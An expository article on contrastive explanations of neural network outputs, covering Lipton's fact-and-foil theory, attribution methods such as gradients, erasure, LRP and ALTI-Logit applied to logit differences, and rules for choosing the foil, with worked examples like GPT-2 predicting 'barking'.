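# Contrastive explanations of neural network decisions: choosing the alternative, and whether stepwise explanations compose

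## What a contrastive explanation is

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?". For a neural network, it explains why the network produced one output rather than a particular alternative. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives an example in which the language model GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The usual explanation methods score each input word by its influence on the output, and they tend to rank the word immediately before the output highest, which here is "from". That word explains why the output has to be something like a verb ending in "-ing", which few people would ask about. But "crying" and "walking" also end in "-ing", so "from" cannot explain why the model preferred "barking" to either of them.

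A contrastive explanation depends on which rejected word the question names. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", their method picked out "dog", which makes "barking" more likely than a verb that does not suit dogs. When they asked why it chose "barking" rather than "walking", the method picked out "stop", because people ask others to stop a nuisance and "walking" does not suggest one. The model, input and output were the same in both cases.

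### Fact and foil

The standard terms come from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who called what happened the "fact" and the alternative to it the "foil". His *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from a causal model of explanation, on which one explains an event by giving a cause of it. But every event has many causes, and not all of them explain it. In an example from his later paper *Making a Difference*, oxygen and a spark both caused a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. People also pick different causes for the same event. A peasant may explain a famine in India by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government's failure to store food. According to Lipton, they are answering different questions. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why it came to India rather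 than to other countries.

Under Lipton's Difference Condition, to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Suppose Smith has paresis, a disease that follows from untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, provided that Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis, but it does not explain why he has the disease and Jones does not.

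Lipton defends this against two rivals, both of which bear on neural networks. One is the exclusion model, which he associates with the philosopher D. Temple. It explains why P rather than Q by explaining P in the ordinary way and then noting that P ruled Q out. Every foil incompatible with the fact would then get the same explanation. A language model puts only one word in each position, so all its foils are incompatible with the fact, and "why barking?" would have the same answer whatever the foil. Lipton's counterexample is a high-altitude race won by Johnson, a high-altitude specialist. The altitude may explain why he won rather than Christie, who is not a specialist, but it does not explain why he won rather than Williams, who is.

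On the other rival account, David Lewis's, an explanation must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. His example was his 1979 trip to Monash University. The invitation from Monash explains why he went there rather than to Oxford, but his wish to see friends does not, since he had friends in both places. Lipton replies that the test accepts causes that are not explanatory. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would no longer explain the choice, but it would still pass the test, because an invitation to Monash could never have caused a trip to Oxford.

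Lipton acknowledges that his condition works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare, as with Smith and Jones. When we ask why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, there is only one case. The same is true when we ask why GPT-2 produced "barking" rather than "crying", because the model ran once, on one input, and did not produce "crying". The word "dog" was present for both outputs, so there is no second case that lacks it. The computed explanations instead use something closer to Lewis's test, applied by degrees. They estimate how much more a given word favours the fact than the foil. "From" favours "barking" and "crying" about equally and is left out, while "dog" favours "barking" and is kept. Lipton also left open what an explanation needs when there are several differences and some of them favour the foil. Most sentences contain such a mix, and the practical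 response has been to give each word a signed number.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that the alternatives form a set, which he called the contrast class. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why it was Adam who ate it, why he chose the apple over other fruit, or why he ate it when he could have handed it back. Hunger is a good answer to the last question and a poor one to the question about fruit. The request for an explanation is therefore incomplete until the context settles the contrast class, and an answer has to favour the fact over the other members of the class. For a language model, asking "why barking?" with no foil in effect makes the whole vocabulary the contrast class. Yin and Neubig object that ordinary explanations mix the evidence for every distinction, including part of speech, tense, number and meaning. Researchers who compute contrastive explanations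 often use a class with only one alternative. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), for instance, uses a single other label as the foil each time.

### What the foil allows an explainer to leave out

Lipton's account attracted computer scientists because a foil gives a principled way to choose which causes to include in an explanation. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on a survey of more than 250 social science publications and concluded that people ask why one event happened instead of another, and that they rarely if ever expect the complete cause. They want one or two causes out of a very large number. Following Lipton, *Explainable AI* (2017) argues that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one, because the explainer needs to understand only the difference between the two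 cases and can leave out any cause the cases share, even without knowing what it is.

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring decision. One cause of a person being hired is that she applied. But her application doesn't explain why the company hired her rather than rejecting her, because she would also have had to apply to be rejected. Nor does her college degree explain why the company hired her rather than another candidate who has one too. Similarly, "because he was hot" is a reasonable explanation of why Mr. Jones opened the window, but it doesn't explain why he did that rather than turn on the air conditioner, because being hot would have explained either choice equally well.

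Lipton adds a reason that has less to do with saving effort. Asking what made the difference to an event partly means asking how things would have been earlier had the event not occurred, and that question is usually too vague to answer. Johnson could lose a race in countless ways, but the question becomes tractable once we stipulate that he lost to Christie. The foil also holds fixed whatever part of the past the two cases share. Lipton illustrates the benefit with a car that belches black smoke. A complete list of the smoke's causes would include many that the engine needs in order to run at all, and an owner who removed one of those might stop the smoke but also disable the car. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally leads the owner to the fault.

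The more the fact and foil have in common, the more a contrastive explanation can leave out. "Crying" shares nearly everything with "barking", which is why one word was enough. If Yin and Neubig had chosen "Tuesday" as the foil, "from" would presumably have been a leading cause again, because "Tuesday" is not a verb. The explanation of why GPT-2 chose "barking" rather than "crying" omits "from", but the model still depended on that word and might not have produced a verb in "-ing" at all without it. An engineer would therefore be mistaken to treat the highlighted words as the only ones the model used.

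### The foil, the reference input and the counterfactual explanation

The literature on explaining neural networks has two neighbouring ideas that are easy to mistake for the foil. Both concern the input.

| Term | What it is | In the barking example |
|---|---|---|
| Foil | Another output, with which one compares the fact | "crying" |
| Reference input | Another input, altered or neutral, with which a method compares the real one | The same sentence with "dog" blanked out |
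| Counterfactual explanation | A change to the input that makes the model give a different output | "dog" replaced by "baby", if the model then continues with "crying" |

Yin and Neubig distinguish contrastive from counterfactual explanations. A contrastive explanation leaves the input unchanged and gives the reason the model predicted the fact instead of the foil. A counterfactual explanation describes how to modify the input so that the foil becomes the more likely prediction. For example, a contrastive explanation might be the word "dog", which is already in the sentence, whereas a counterfactual explanation might be to change "dog" to "baby", though quite different changes might work equally well.

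The alternative output and the reference input are used together in practice because one way to find out what "dog" contributes is to remove it and see how the scores change. The sentence with the word removed is the reference input. In one of their methods, Yin and Neubig set the word's numerical representation to zero. Jacovi and colleagues replace the word with a mask, a placeholder, and use models whose training included such placeholders, so that the altered sentence is not entirely unlike the training data. The altered sentence is only a baseline for measurement, so it need not make the model produce "crying". Computing a contrastive explanation this way therefore involves two separate choices, an output to compare with and an input to compare with, and changing either can change the result.

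Some of the confusion arises because the distinction between contrastive and counterfactual explanations blurs when there are only two classes, as *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out. A program that refuses a loan could only have granted it, so any change that overturns the refusal produces the foil. With tens of thousands of possible next words, however, a change that removes "barking" may produce "running" when the question was about "crying". The term "foil" is also used inconsistently. Jacovi and colleagues describe a foil as an alternative obtained by artificially altering the input, and use "surrogate" for an alternative taken from a second real case, such as Jones's health. In their calculations, though, the foil is an output, one of the labels that the classifier did not choose.

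### Tokens, logits and attribution scores

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prefix, meaning the prompt and all the tokens generated so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This raw score is the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Writing z(a) for the logit of token a and p(a) for its probability:

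p(a) = exp(z(a)) / [sum of exp(z(v)) over every token v in the vocabulary]

The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another. Taking logarithms gives

log [p(barking) / p(crying)] = z(barking) − z(crying)

The right-hand side is the logit difference between fact and foil. If "barking" had a logit of 5 and "crying" a logit of 3, the difference would be 2 and "barking" would be about 7.4 times as probable as "crying". This ratio depends only on the two logits, whereas the probability of "barking" on its own depends, through the denominator, on the logit of every token in the vocabulary. The logit difference is therefore convenient to explain.

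The program that runs the model then selects one token, either the most probable or one sampled from these probabilities, and appends it to the prefix. The model computes new logits for the longer prefix, and the cycle repeats until the text ends. Classifiers of the kind that Jacovi and colleagues study also compute logits and apply a softmax, but only once and over a short list of labels.

An attribution assigns each part of the input a score for its contribution to an output. If the scores are signed, a positive score for "dog" means that the word raised the output, and a negative score means that the word lowered it. A contrastive attribution usually explains the logit of the fact minus the logit of the foil, so a positive score means that the word raised the fact's logit relative to the foil's.

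Such scores are faithful if they describe the model correctly, and they can look plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined text classifiers in which a selector highlights some of the words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. They trained another network to guess the classifier's decision from only the positions of the highlights. On a set of news articles, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 25% for random guessing. The positions therefore carried information that nobody reading the highlighted words would think to look for, although Jacovi and Goldberg grant that this does not prove the predictor used it. Similarly, any English speaker would give "dog" as the reason for "barking", so a score that agrees is weak evidence that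 GPT-2 relied on that word.

The barking example leaves two questions open. The first is how often, and how much, the explanation of an output changes with the foil. A single sentence shows only that it can change, so whoever picks the foil, whether a person or a program, may also be picking the explanation. The second is whether explanations of individual steps add up to an explanation of a conclusion. "Barking" is only one step, but a model that writes out a page of reasoning selects hundreds of tokens, each against its own foils and after a prefix that contains the earlier selections. Even if every token has a contrastive explanation, Lipton's examples give no reason to assume that these together explain the conclusion, because they concern one event at a time.

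## Explaining the score difference between two outputs

Once the foil is chosen, the next step is to divide the logit difference between fact and foil among the words of the input. The most direct way is to score each word's contribution to the fact and to the foil, then subtract the second score from the first. The table shows this for three words of "Can you stop the dog from", using invented scores.

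| | stop | dog | from | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to "barking" | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Contribution to "crying" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Contribution to "walking" | −0.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| "Barking" minus "crying" | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0 | 2.0 |
| "Barking" minus "walking" | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.7 |

In this example, the three scores in each row add up to the verb's whole logit. An explanation of "barking" alone would rank "from" first, because it contributes half of the total. But "from" adds 3.0 to all three verbs, so it cancels out in both comparisons. "Dog" accounts for 1.8 of the 2.0 difference between "barking" and "crying". It accounts for only 0.2 of the difference between "barking" and "walking", since "walking" also suits dogs, and "stop" accounts for 1.5.

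The subtraction also loses information about whether a word favoured the fact or counted against the foil, which only the separate rows show. "Stop" scores 1.5 against "walking" because it raises "barking" by 1.0 and lowers "walking" by 0.5. A word that raised "barking" by 1.5 and had no effect on "walking" would get the same score.

### Gradients and erasure

A language model begins by converting each input token into a list of numbers, the token's embedding. Yin and Neubig took three established ways of scoring tokens and applied each of them to the difference between two outputs. Write x_i for the embedding of token i, q(a) for the model's output for token a, and Q for q(fact) − q(foil). The scores for token i are:

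- Contrastive gradient norm: the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ∇_i Q
- Contrastive gradient × input: ∇_i Q · x_i
- Contrastive erasure: Q(full input) − Q(input with x_i set to zero)

The gradient ∇_i Q lists, for each number in the embedding, the rate at which Q would change if that number changed slightly. The gradient norm measures how sensitive the comparison is to the token. Gradient × input multiplies each rate by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the products. Erasure runs the model again without the token and records how far Q falls.

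The gradient norm cannot show which of the two outputs a word favours. Absolute values are never negative, so "dog" gets a positive score whether it pushes the model towards "barking" or towards "crying". Swapping fact and foil turns Q into −Q and changes the sign of every slope, but the sum of the absolute values stays the same, so "why barking rather than crying?" and "why crying rather than barking?" get the same answer. Yin and Neubig left the gradient norm out of their study with human participants partly for this reason. Evidence that the two outputs share still cancels, because the method subtracts the slopes before it takes absolute values. Computing a gradient norm for each output and then subtracting would not work. If "dog" raised "barking" exactly as steeply as it lowered "crying", the two norms would be equal and their difference would be zero, even though "dog" was decisive.

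The other two methods give signed scores. Gradient × input takes little compute, since one backward pass yields the slopes for every token, but slopes describe only small changes. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that gradient methods explain the derivatives of the output, not its actual value.

Erasure measures a real change in the output, but it requires one extra run for each token. Yin and Neubig warn that this may become intractable with long inputs and many foils. Input length is the bigger obstacle, because each run yields logits for the whole vocabulary, so the same runs can serve any number of foils. Erasure can also understate the importance of redundant words. If either of two words is enough to show that the sentence is about a dog, removing just one changes the output little, so both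 score close to zero.

Yin and Neubig don't specify whether q is a logit or a probability. They call it the model's output, "such as the output logit", but they describe the result as raising the probability of one token while lowering that of another. Later researchers have mostly used logits. Logits and log-probabilities give the same contrastive scores because the softmax denominator cancels. Raw probabilities give different scores, and the difference can be large.

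### Passing the difference back through the network

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer holds one vector for each token position and updates these vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other positions, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes the logit of each token a as the dot product of the final position's vector, h, with an output vector U(a) that belongs to that token. Hence

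z(fact) − z(foil) = h · (U(fact) − U(foil))

The logit difference has the same form as a single logit, so a method that can explain one can explain the other.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the whole of this number and passes it back, layer by layer, until it reaches the input tokens. Suppose a neuron has the value 10, of which 8 came from one neuron in the layer below and 2 from another. If the upper neuron has a relevance of 5, LRP gives 4 to the first and 1 to the second. In general, when neuron j has the value a_j = [sum over i of a_i w_ij],

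R_i = sum over j of (a_i w_ij / a_j) R_j

where R stands for relevance and w_ij for the weight between the two neurons. In practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If every layer passes on all the relevance that it receives, the scores of the input tokens add up to the logit difference.

Real transformers depart from this in two places. The first is the constant terms, or biases, that many networks add to their sums. Arras and colleagues note that biases absorb some relevance, so the total is exact only if every bias is zero. The second is attention, which multiplies vectors by weights that the model computes from the tokens. Earlier versions of LRP treat those weights as constants. AttnLRP, a variant from 2024, instead splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors and uses gradient × input to pass relevance through the softmax that produced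 the weights. The softmax step doesn't conserve relevance. Arras and colleagues defend it by arguing that a softmax can have a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero, so part of the output behaves like a bias.

All of these rules are linear in the relevance, so doubling the relevance going in doubles the relevance coming out. Running LRP once on the logit difference therefore gives the same scores as running it separately on fact and foil and subtracting, as in the table. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) applies LRP to transformers in this way and describes gradient × input as the special case of LRP with no special treatment for the non-linear parts.

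The idea came from image classification. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), plain LRP produced the same heatmap for "zebra" and "African elephant" in an image containing both animals, but a contrastive version highlighted only the zebra for "zebra". *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) used gradients to answer "why P, rather than Q?" questions about image classifiers, and it also left the image unaltered.

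In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to examine mistakes by language models. In one case, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and forbade commas, but Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, ranked a comma above the word "and". With the comma as fact and "and" as foil, the word "commas" in the prompt should have had a clearly negative attribution score. It did in the larger Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B.

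Tan and colleagues analysed only cases with a logit difference greater than 1, meaning the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the right one. Low-precision arithmetic can shift logits by about 0.5, so a smaller difference might have been partly a rounding error. Their heat maps show each score relative to the largest one in the prompt, excluding special tokens such as the start-of-text marker, which often have very large scores. A reader therefore can't add up the displayed scores to recover the logit difference.

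### ALTI-Logit

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, divide the logit difference in another way. In a transformer, each attention block and each MLP adds its output to the vector at its position. The final vector is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding and these outputs, and each term contributes separately to each logit. An attention block's output is itself a sum of vectors, one from each position it draws on, so its contribution can be divided further among those positions.

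But a contribution from the fifth position may come partly from words other than the fifth, because by the middle layers attention has mixed information from other words into the vector at each position. Ferrando and colleagues offer a simple version, Logit, which ignores this mixing, and a fuller version, ALTI-Logit, which estimates it. ALTI-Logit estimates what proportion of each vector came from each vector in the layer below, then multiplies these proportions through the layers to reach the original tokens. In their illustration, the vectors at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its score is 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6.

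The contrastive score of a token is its score for the fact minus its score for the foil. When GPT-2 had to choose between "has" and "have" in one sentence, the method attributed the choice of "has" mainly to "report", the noun the verb must agree with. The mixing proportions are the same for every pair of outputs, so changing the foil changes only the logit contributions they multiply.

ALTI-Logit doesn't trace the contributions of the MLPs back to the input words, as Arras and colleagues note. For example, Ferrando and colleagues found that after "William described this", one component of an MLP raised the logit of "movie" relative to "movies", evidently because of "this". ALTI-Logit assigns that contribution to the MLP rather than to the word. The word scores can therefore add up to much less than the full logit difference, and a word with a low score may still have been important. Ferrando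 and colleagues recommend the method as a debugging tool, to be used alongside others.

### Projecting onto the direction between two classes

Jacovi and colleagues also begin with the logit difference, but they use it to simplify the model's internal representation. Their classifiers compute each label's logit as the dot product of a final vector h with that label's weights, w. Let u = w(fact) − w(foil). The logit difference is then u · h, so the comparison depends only on the component of h that lies along u. Jacovi and colleagues keep that component and remove everything else:

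C(h) = (u uᵀ / uᵀu) h = [(u · h) / (u · u)] u

Any direction v at right angles to u satisfies v · w(fact) = v · w(foil), so it supports both labels equally. For example, in a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies, one direction might represent medical work in general and support "dentist" and "surgeon" equally. The projection for that pair would remove this direction, while the projection for "dentist" and "accountant" would presumably keep part of it. Removing such directions may change the two logits, but only by the same amount, although Jacovi and colleagues say that it has no influence on them.

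The projected vector doesn't identify any input words, since all it retains is a single number multiplied by a fixed direction. To attribute that number to something in the input, Jacovi and colleagues intervene. They either mask a word or remove a whole concept, such as the overlap between two sentences, by repeatedly deleting every direction in h from which a linear classifier could detect it. Then they compare the fact's share of the probability before and after:

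δ = p(fact) / [p(fact) + p(foil)] − p′(fact) / [p′(fact) + p′(foil)]

where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the intervention. The first fraction equals 1 / (1 + exp(−(z(fact) − z(foil)))), and the second has the same form, so δ depends only on the two logit differences. In the example at the start, removing "dog" would reduce the difference between "barking" and "crying" from 2.0 to 0.2. The share of "barking" would fall from 0.88 to 0.55, and δ would be 0.33. If the difference had been 8.0 to begin with, the same loss of 1.8 would give a δ of only 0.002. A small δ can therefore mean either that a word did little or that the model had plenty of other evidence.

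The projection does not change δ, because C(h) and h have the same dot product with u. The difference δ is contrastive because it ignores every label except the two being compared. The projection is useful for isolating the part of the representation that bears on the choice.

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) describes a similar-sounding method that compares two inputs rather than two outputs. The method subtracts the internal vectors for "the cold dog" from those for "the hot dog" and converts the result into vocabulary words, including "fried" and "crispy".

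### Why a single logit is a poor thing to explain

Subtracting the foil's logit does more than shorten the explanation. A single logit contains an arbitrary component that has no effect on the model's probabilities. Take any number c that may depend on the input but is the same for every output, and add it to all the logits. The probability of token a becomes

exp(z(a) + c) / [sum over v of exp(z(v) + c)] = exp(c) exp(z(a)) / [exp(c) × sum over v of exp(z(v))] = p(a)

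The probabilities haven't changed, so the altered model would produce the same text as the original. But the gradient of the fact's logit has changed from ∇z(fact) to ∇z(fact) + ∇c, and the explanation of that logit has changed with it. In the logit difference, c cancels:

∇[(z(fact) + c) − (z(foil) + c)] = ∇[z(fact) − z(foil)]

For example, let c be 5 whenever "dog" is in the sentence and 0 otherwise. The contributions of "dog" to "barking", "crying" and "walking" rise from 2.0, 0.2 and 1.8 to 7.0, 5.2 and 6.8. An explanation of the logit of "barking" would now rank "dog" above "from", although the model's behaviour has not changed. The contrastive scores for "dog" are still 1.8 against "crying" and 0.2 against "walking".

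Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, make this argument about image classifiers, starting with linear ones. Adding the same amount to a feature's weight for every class leaves the predictions unchanged, but it can make the feature's score for any single class arbitrarily large. They conclude that single-class scores are not a proper way to explain a classification.

Someone who asks why the model said "barking" is asking about its choice, which c does not affect. Two networks with different values of c do differ internally, because c is part of what they compute, and that difference would matter to someone studying the mechanism. But the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly favor any value of c.

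With only two classes, contrastive explanations may differ little from plain ones. On a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, Eberle and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between plain and contrastive LRP. They suggest that plain LRP already contrasts the two classes. This may be because the standard training loss pushes the two logits in opposite directions by equal amounts, so if both start near zero, they tend to end up as approximate negatives of each other. Subtracting one from the other then roughly doubles every relevance score without changing the ranking.

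### Ordinary explanations as mixtures of contrasts

Explaining the fact's log-probability instead of its logit also gets rid of c. The logarithm of the softmax formula is

log p(t) = z(t) − log [sum over j of exp(z(j))]

where t is the fact and j runs over every possible output. Differentiating gives

∇ log p(t) = ∇z(t) − [sum over j of p(j) ∇z(j)]

Since the probabilities add up to one, ∇z(t) equals the sum over j of p(j) ∇z(t). Substituting that for the first term gives

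∇ log p(t) = sum over j of p(j) ∇(z(t) − z(j))

Each term on the right is a contrastive gradient with output j as the foil, weighted by the probability of j. The term where j is the fact is zero. So a gradient explanation of the log-probability, which has no explicit foil, is an average of contrastive explanations in which more probable foils have more weight.

If "barking", "crying" and "walking" were the entire vocabulary, the logits in the table would give them probabilities of 0.76, 0.10 and 0.14. If the scores came from gradient × input, "stop" would score 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.14 × 1.5 = 0.23 for the log-probability of "barking", and "dog" would score 0.10 × 1.8 + 0.14 × 0.2 = 0.21. "From" would score zero, as it does in each separate comparison. "Stop" and "dog" would therefore look about equally important, even though "dog" scores nine times as high as "stop" when "barking" is compared with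 "crying", and "stop" scores over seven times as high as "dog" when "barking" is compared with "walking".

This weakens one of Yin and Neubig's objections to ordinary explanations and supports another. If we explain the log-probability and the likely alternatives are all verbs ending in "-ing", "from" need not dominate an explanation without a foil. But the explanation still mixes the reasons for rejecting different alternatives, as they argue.

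The same calculation gives misleading scores when applied to raw probabilities. Gradient × input on p(barking) − p(crying) gives "stop" a score of 0.17 and "dog" 0.32, compared with 0.2 and 1.8 on the logit difference. The importance of "stop" relative to "dog" has risen from a ninth to more than a half because of "walking", which wasn't part of the question. "Stop" takes probability away from "walking", and most of that probability goes to "barking".

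Wang and Wang reached the mixture from the other direction. They wanted a contrastive explanation that took account of all the other classes, and they proposed the weighted contrast:

S(t) − [sum over s ≠ t of α(s) S(s)], with α(s) = exp(z(s)) / [sum over k ≠ t of exp(z(k))]

Here S(s) is an ordinary explanation of the logit of class s, and the weights α are the probabilities of the other classes, rescaled to sum to one. They then proved that, for gradient methods, explaining the softmax probability of class t gives an equivalent result. The gradient of p(t) is p(t) times the gradient of log p(t). By the derivation above, this equals p(t)(1 − p(t)) times the weighted contrast, so the two explanations differ only in scale.

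Their paper also describes two simpler schemes. One subtracts the plain average of all the other classes, which left the explanation almost unchanged on a set of 200 bird species. The other subtracts only the strongest competitor, so the explanations of the two leading classes are exact opposites and the third class does not affect either.

In one of Wang and Wang's examples, the classifier gave a photograph of a seabird a probability of 0.73 of being a northern fulmar and 0.22 of being a black-footed albatross. Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to highlight regions of an image, highlighted the bird for both species. Blurring the regions that supposedly counted against "albatross" reduced the albatross probability to 0.01. When they chose the regions by the weighted contrast instead, blurring them raised it to 0.84.

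Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) point out in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* that explaining the probability was already common before the paper they reviewed. They see that paper's value in showing that the resulting explanation is contrastive. Wang and Wang complain that researchers and software libraries switch between logits and probabilities without saying so. This in effect switches between an explanation with no foil and one in which the model's own probabilities determine the foils.

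The mixture is least useful when the model is nearly certain. The factor p(t)(1 − p(t)) is then close to zero, so all the scores shrink, although their ranking stays the same. Eriksson and colleagues also found that the weighted explanation of a dominant class looked much like the ordinary one. They suggest that the explanations of the many improbable classes largely cancel one another and are in any case several times weaker than that of the dominant class. They add that if the model was certain but wrong, it would still be useful to compare its answer with one particular class, the correct one.

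The averaging is exact only for gradients, which describe very small changes. Erasing a word is a large change, and it can bring back alternatives that the word had ruled out. Suppose the vocabulary also contains 10,000 words like "Tuesday". The word "from" contributes −8 to each of their logits, and "stop" and "dog" contribute nothing. With "from" in the sentence, these words have a combined probability of about 0.6%, so gradient × input on the log-probability of "barking" gives "from" a score of only 0.07. Erasing "from" raises all their logits from −8 to 0, and the probability of "barking" falls from 75% to 0.2%. The erasure score is the fall in log-probability, which is 5.9 for "from" and about 0.5 for "dog". The gradient compares "barking" with the words that are still likely, whereas erasure also compares it with those that "from" had ruled out. With "crying" as the foil, "from" scores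 zero by either method.

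## How methods choose the foil

In the barking example, someone picked "crying" and "walking" as foils before any calculation. A program that explains thousands of outputs needs a rule for picking foils. Researchers have used seven such rules, and the choice of rule determines which question the explanation answers.

| Rule | What goes in | Foil that comes out | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
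| The user names it | The user's question | The output the user had in mind | Why not the output I expected? |
| Runner-up | The model's scores | The output with the second-highest score | Why not the output that came closest? |
| Minimal pair | A dataset of paired sentences | A word that differs from the fact in one respect | What settles that one respect? |
| Correct answer | A wrong output and a reference answer | The right output | Why did the model get this wrong? |
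| Average | The model's probabilities | Every other output, usually weighted by its probability | Why not anything else the model might have produced? |
| Predicted choice | Records of people's decisions | The output a typical person would choose | Why not what most people would choose? |
| Search | The input and limits on how it may change | The output that the cheapest change leads to | What small change would have altered the output? |

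### Foils that the user names

Yin and Neubig chose their own foils for "barking". *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) gives another example of how the explanation can depend on the foil. The question is where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, and the answer is "the drawer". For someone who expected "on the bed", the relevant words are "not in use", because a pillow case on a bed is in use, while for someone who expected "in the laundry hamper", the relevant word is "clean".

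This rule fails when the user has no definite alternative in mind, or has one that the model cannot score. A language model scores one token at a time, so if the user expected "Can you stop the dog from making a mess", the foil has to be "making", which could also begin "making a noise". The foil should also resemble the fact. According to Miller, Lipton requires the two to have largely similar histories.

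Naming a foil also takes effort, because the user must first form an opinion. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues had one group of participants decide before seeing the program's recommendation, and used each participant's decision as the foil. When the decision matched the recommendation, the program gave an ordinary explanation because there was nothing to contrast.

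### The runner-up

A method can always use the output with the second-highest score as the foil, since the model has already computed it. This choice can give a sensible question when the classes are few and clearly distinct. Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues used this rule for handwritten digits in *CDeepEx*. In one example, the classifier's second choice for a 4 was a 9, and they explained the classification by the gap at the top of the 4, which would have to close to make a 9.

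The rule works less well with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, because many tokens are variants of one another. Suppose a model continues "The storm clouds over the harbour were" with "grey", and gives "grey" a probability of 0.40, "gray" 0.25, "dark" 0.15 and "white" 0.02. The runner-up is the same word in American spelling. A faithful explanation of why the model produced "grey" rather than "gray" would probably highlight "harbour", whose British spelling makes "grey" more likely. That would correctly explain the spelling, but it would not help a reader who wondered why the clouds were not white, for whom the important word is presumably "storm". Using "dark" as the foil would not help much either, because it means nearly the same thing as "grey" here. Whatever favours one over the other is likely to be a matter of style.

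Word fragments cause a different problem. If the vocabulary splits "Marcus" into "Mar" and "cus", and "Marianne" into "Mar" and "ianne", the model chooses between the two names only at the second token. At the first token, the runner-up to "Mar" might be "The", and comparing those two would address only whether to begin with a name. The runner-up can also be a fragment that begins the same word as the fact. If the fact is "barking" and the runner-up is "bark", the model might have followed "bark" with "ing" and produced the same sentence.

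One remedy is to group the variants. In the example above, "grey" and "gray" together have a probability of 0.65, so with "white" as the foil, one could explain log(0.65 / 0.02), which is about 3.5. But this requires deciding which tokens count as the same answer, and "dark" would be a borderline case.

The main experiments with runner-up foils avoided these difficulties by using short lists of labels. Feghahati and colleagues used the ten digits as labels in the comparisons above. Ross and colleagues used film reviews with two labels, newsgroup posts with six, and multiple-choice questions about short texts.

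van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, also always used the runner-up. Their method collects data points similar to the one in question, labels them with the model's outputs, and trains a small decision tree to separate the foil class from all the others. The original data point ends up in one leaf of this tree. The program then finds the nearest leaf that predicts the foil, and the explanation consists of the conditions that lead to the second leaf but not to the first. Over three small datasets and four kinds of model, the explanations averaged 1.33 conditions, and the trees agreed with the models closely, with an average F1 score of 0.93 out of 1.

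Such a tree requires another choice even after the foil class is chosen, because several leaves may predict that class and each gives a different explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues took the nearest leaf to keep the explanation short, but they note that it may cover only a few data points or classify them badly. Their sample explanation is short but appears to be backwards. It says that for an iris to be Versicolor rather than Setosa, its petals should be at most 0.8 cm wide, but Setosa is the species with the narrow petals.

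They acknowledge that the second most likely class may not be the contrast the user wants. Buçinca and colleagues object more strongly, arguing that a foil chosen as the closest class reflects the model and need not match how people think about the task.

### Minimal pairs

Linguists test grammar with pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible. The BLiMP dataset has 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs, each set for one grammatical pattern. Yin and Neubig used 12 of these sets. In one pair, "Many teenagers were helping" continues with either "themselves" or "herself". The grammatical word is the fact, the ungrammatical one is the foil, and the choice between them should depend on "teenagers". Because the researcher knows in advance what a good explanation should highlight, the pairs can be used to test explanations.

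The dataset supplies the fact as well as the foil. The explanation therefore concerns how the model scores one given word relative to another, even if it would have produced neither. If the model scores the ungrammatical word higher, the logit difference is negative, and the question "why the grammatical word rather than the other?" has a false premise.

Minimal pairs also sometimes differ in more than the feature being tested. "Herself" differs from "themselves" in gender as well as number. Another BLiMP pair contrasts "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" with "Amanda was respected by some picture" to test whether a model's predictions follow the rule that only living things can respect someone. But "waitresses" is plural and "picture" is singular, so "some" may lead the model to favour "waitresses" because it is plural. An explanation that highlighted "some" might then be faithful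 to the model and still fail the test.

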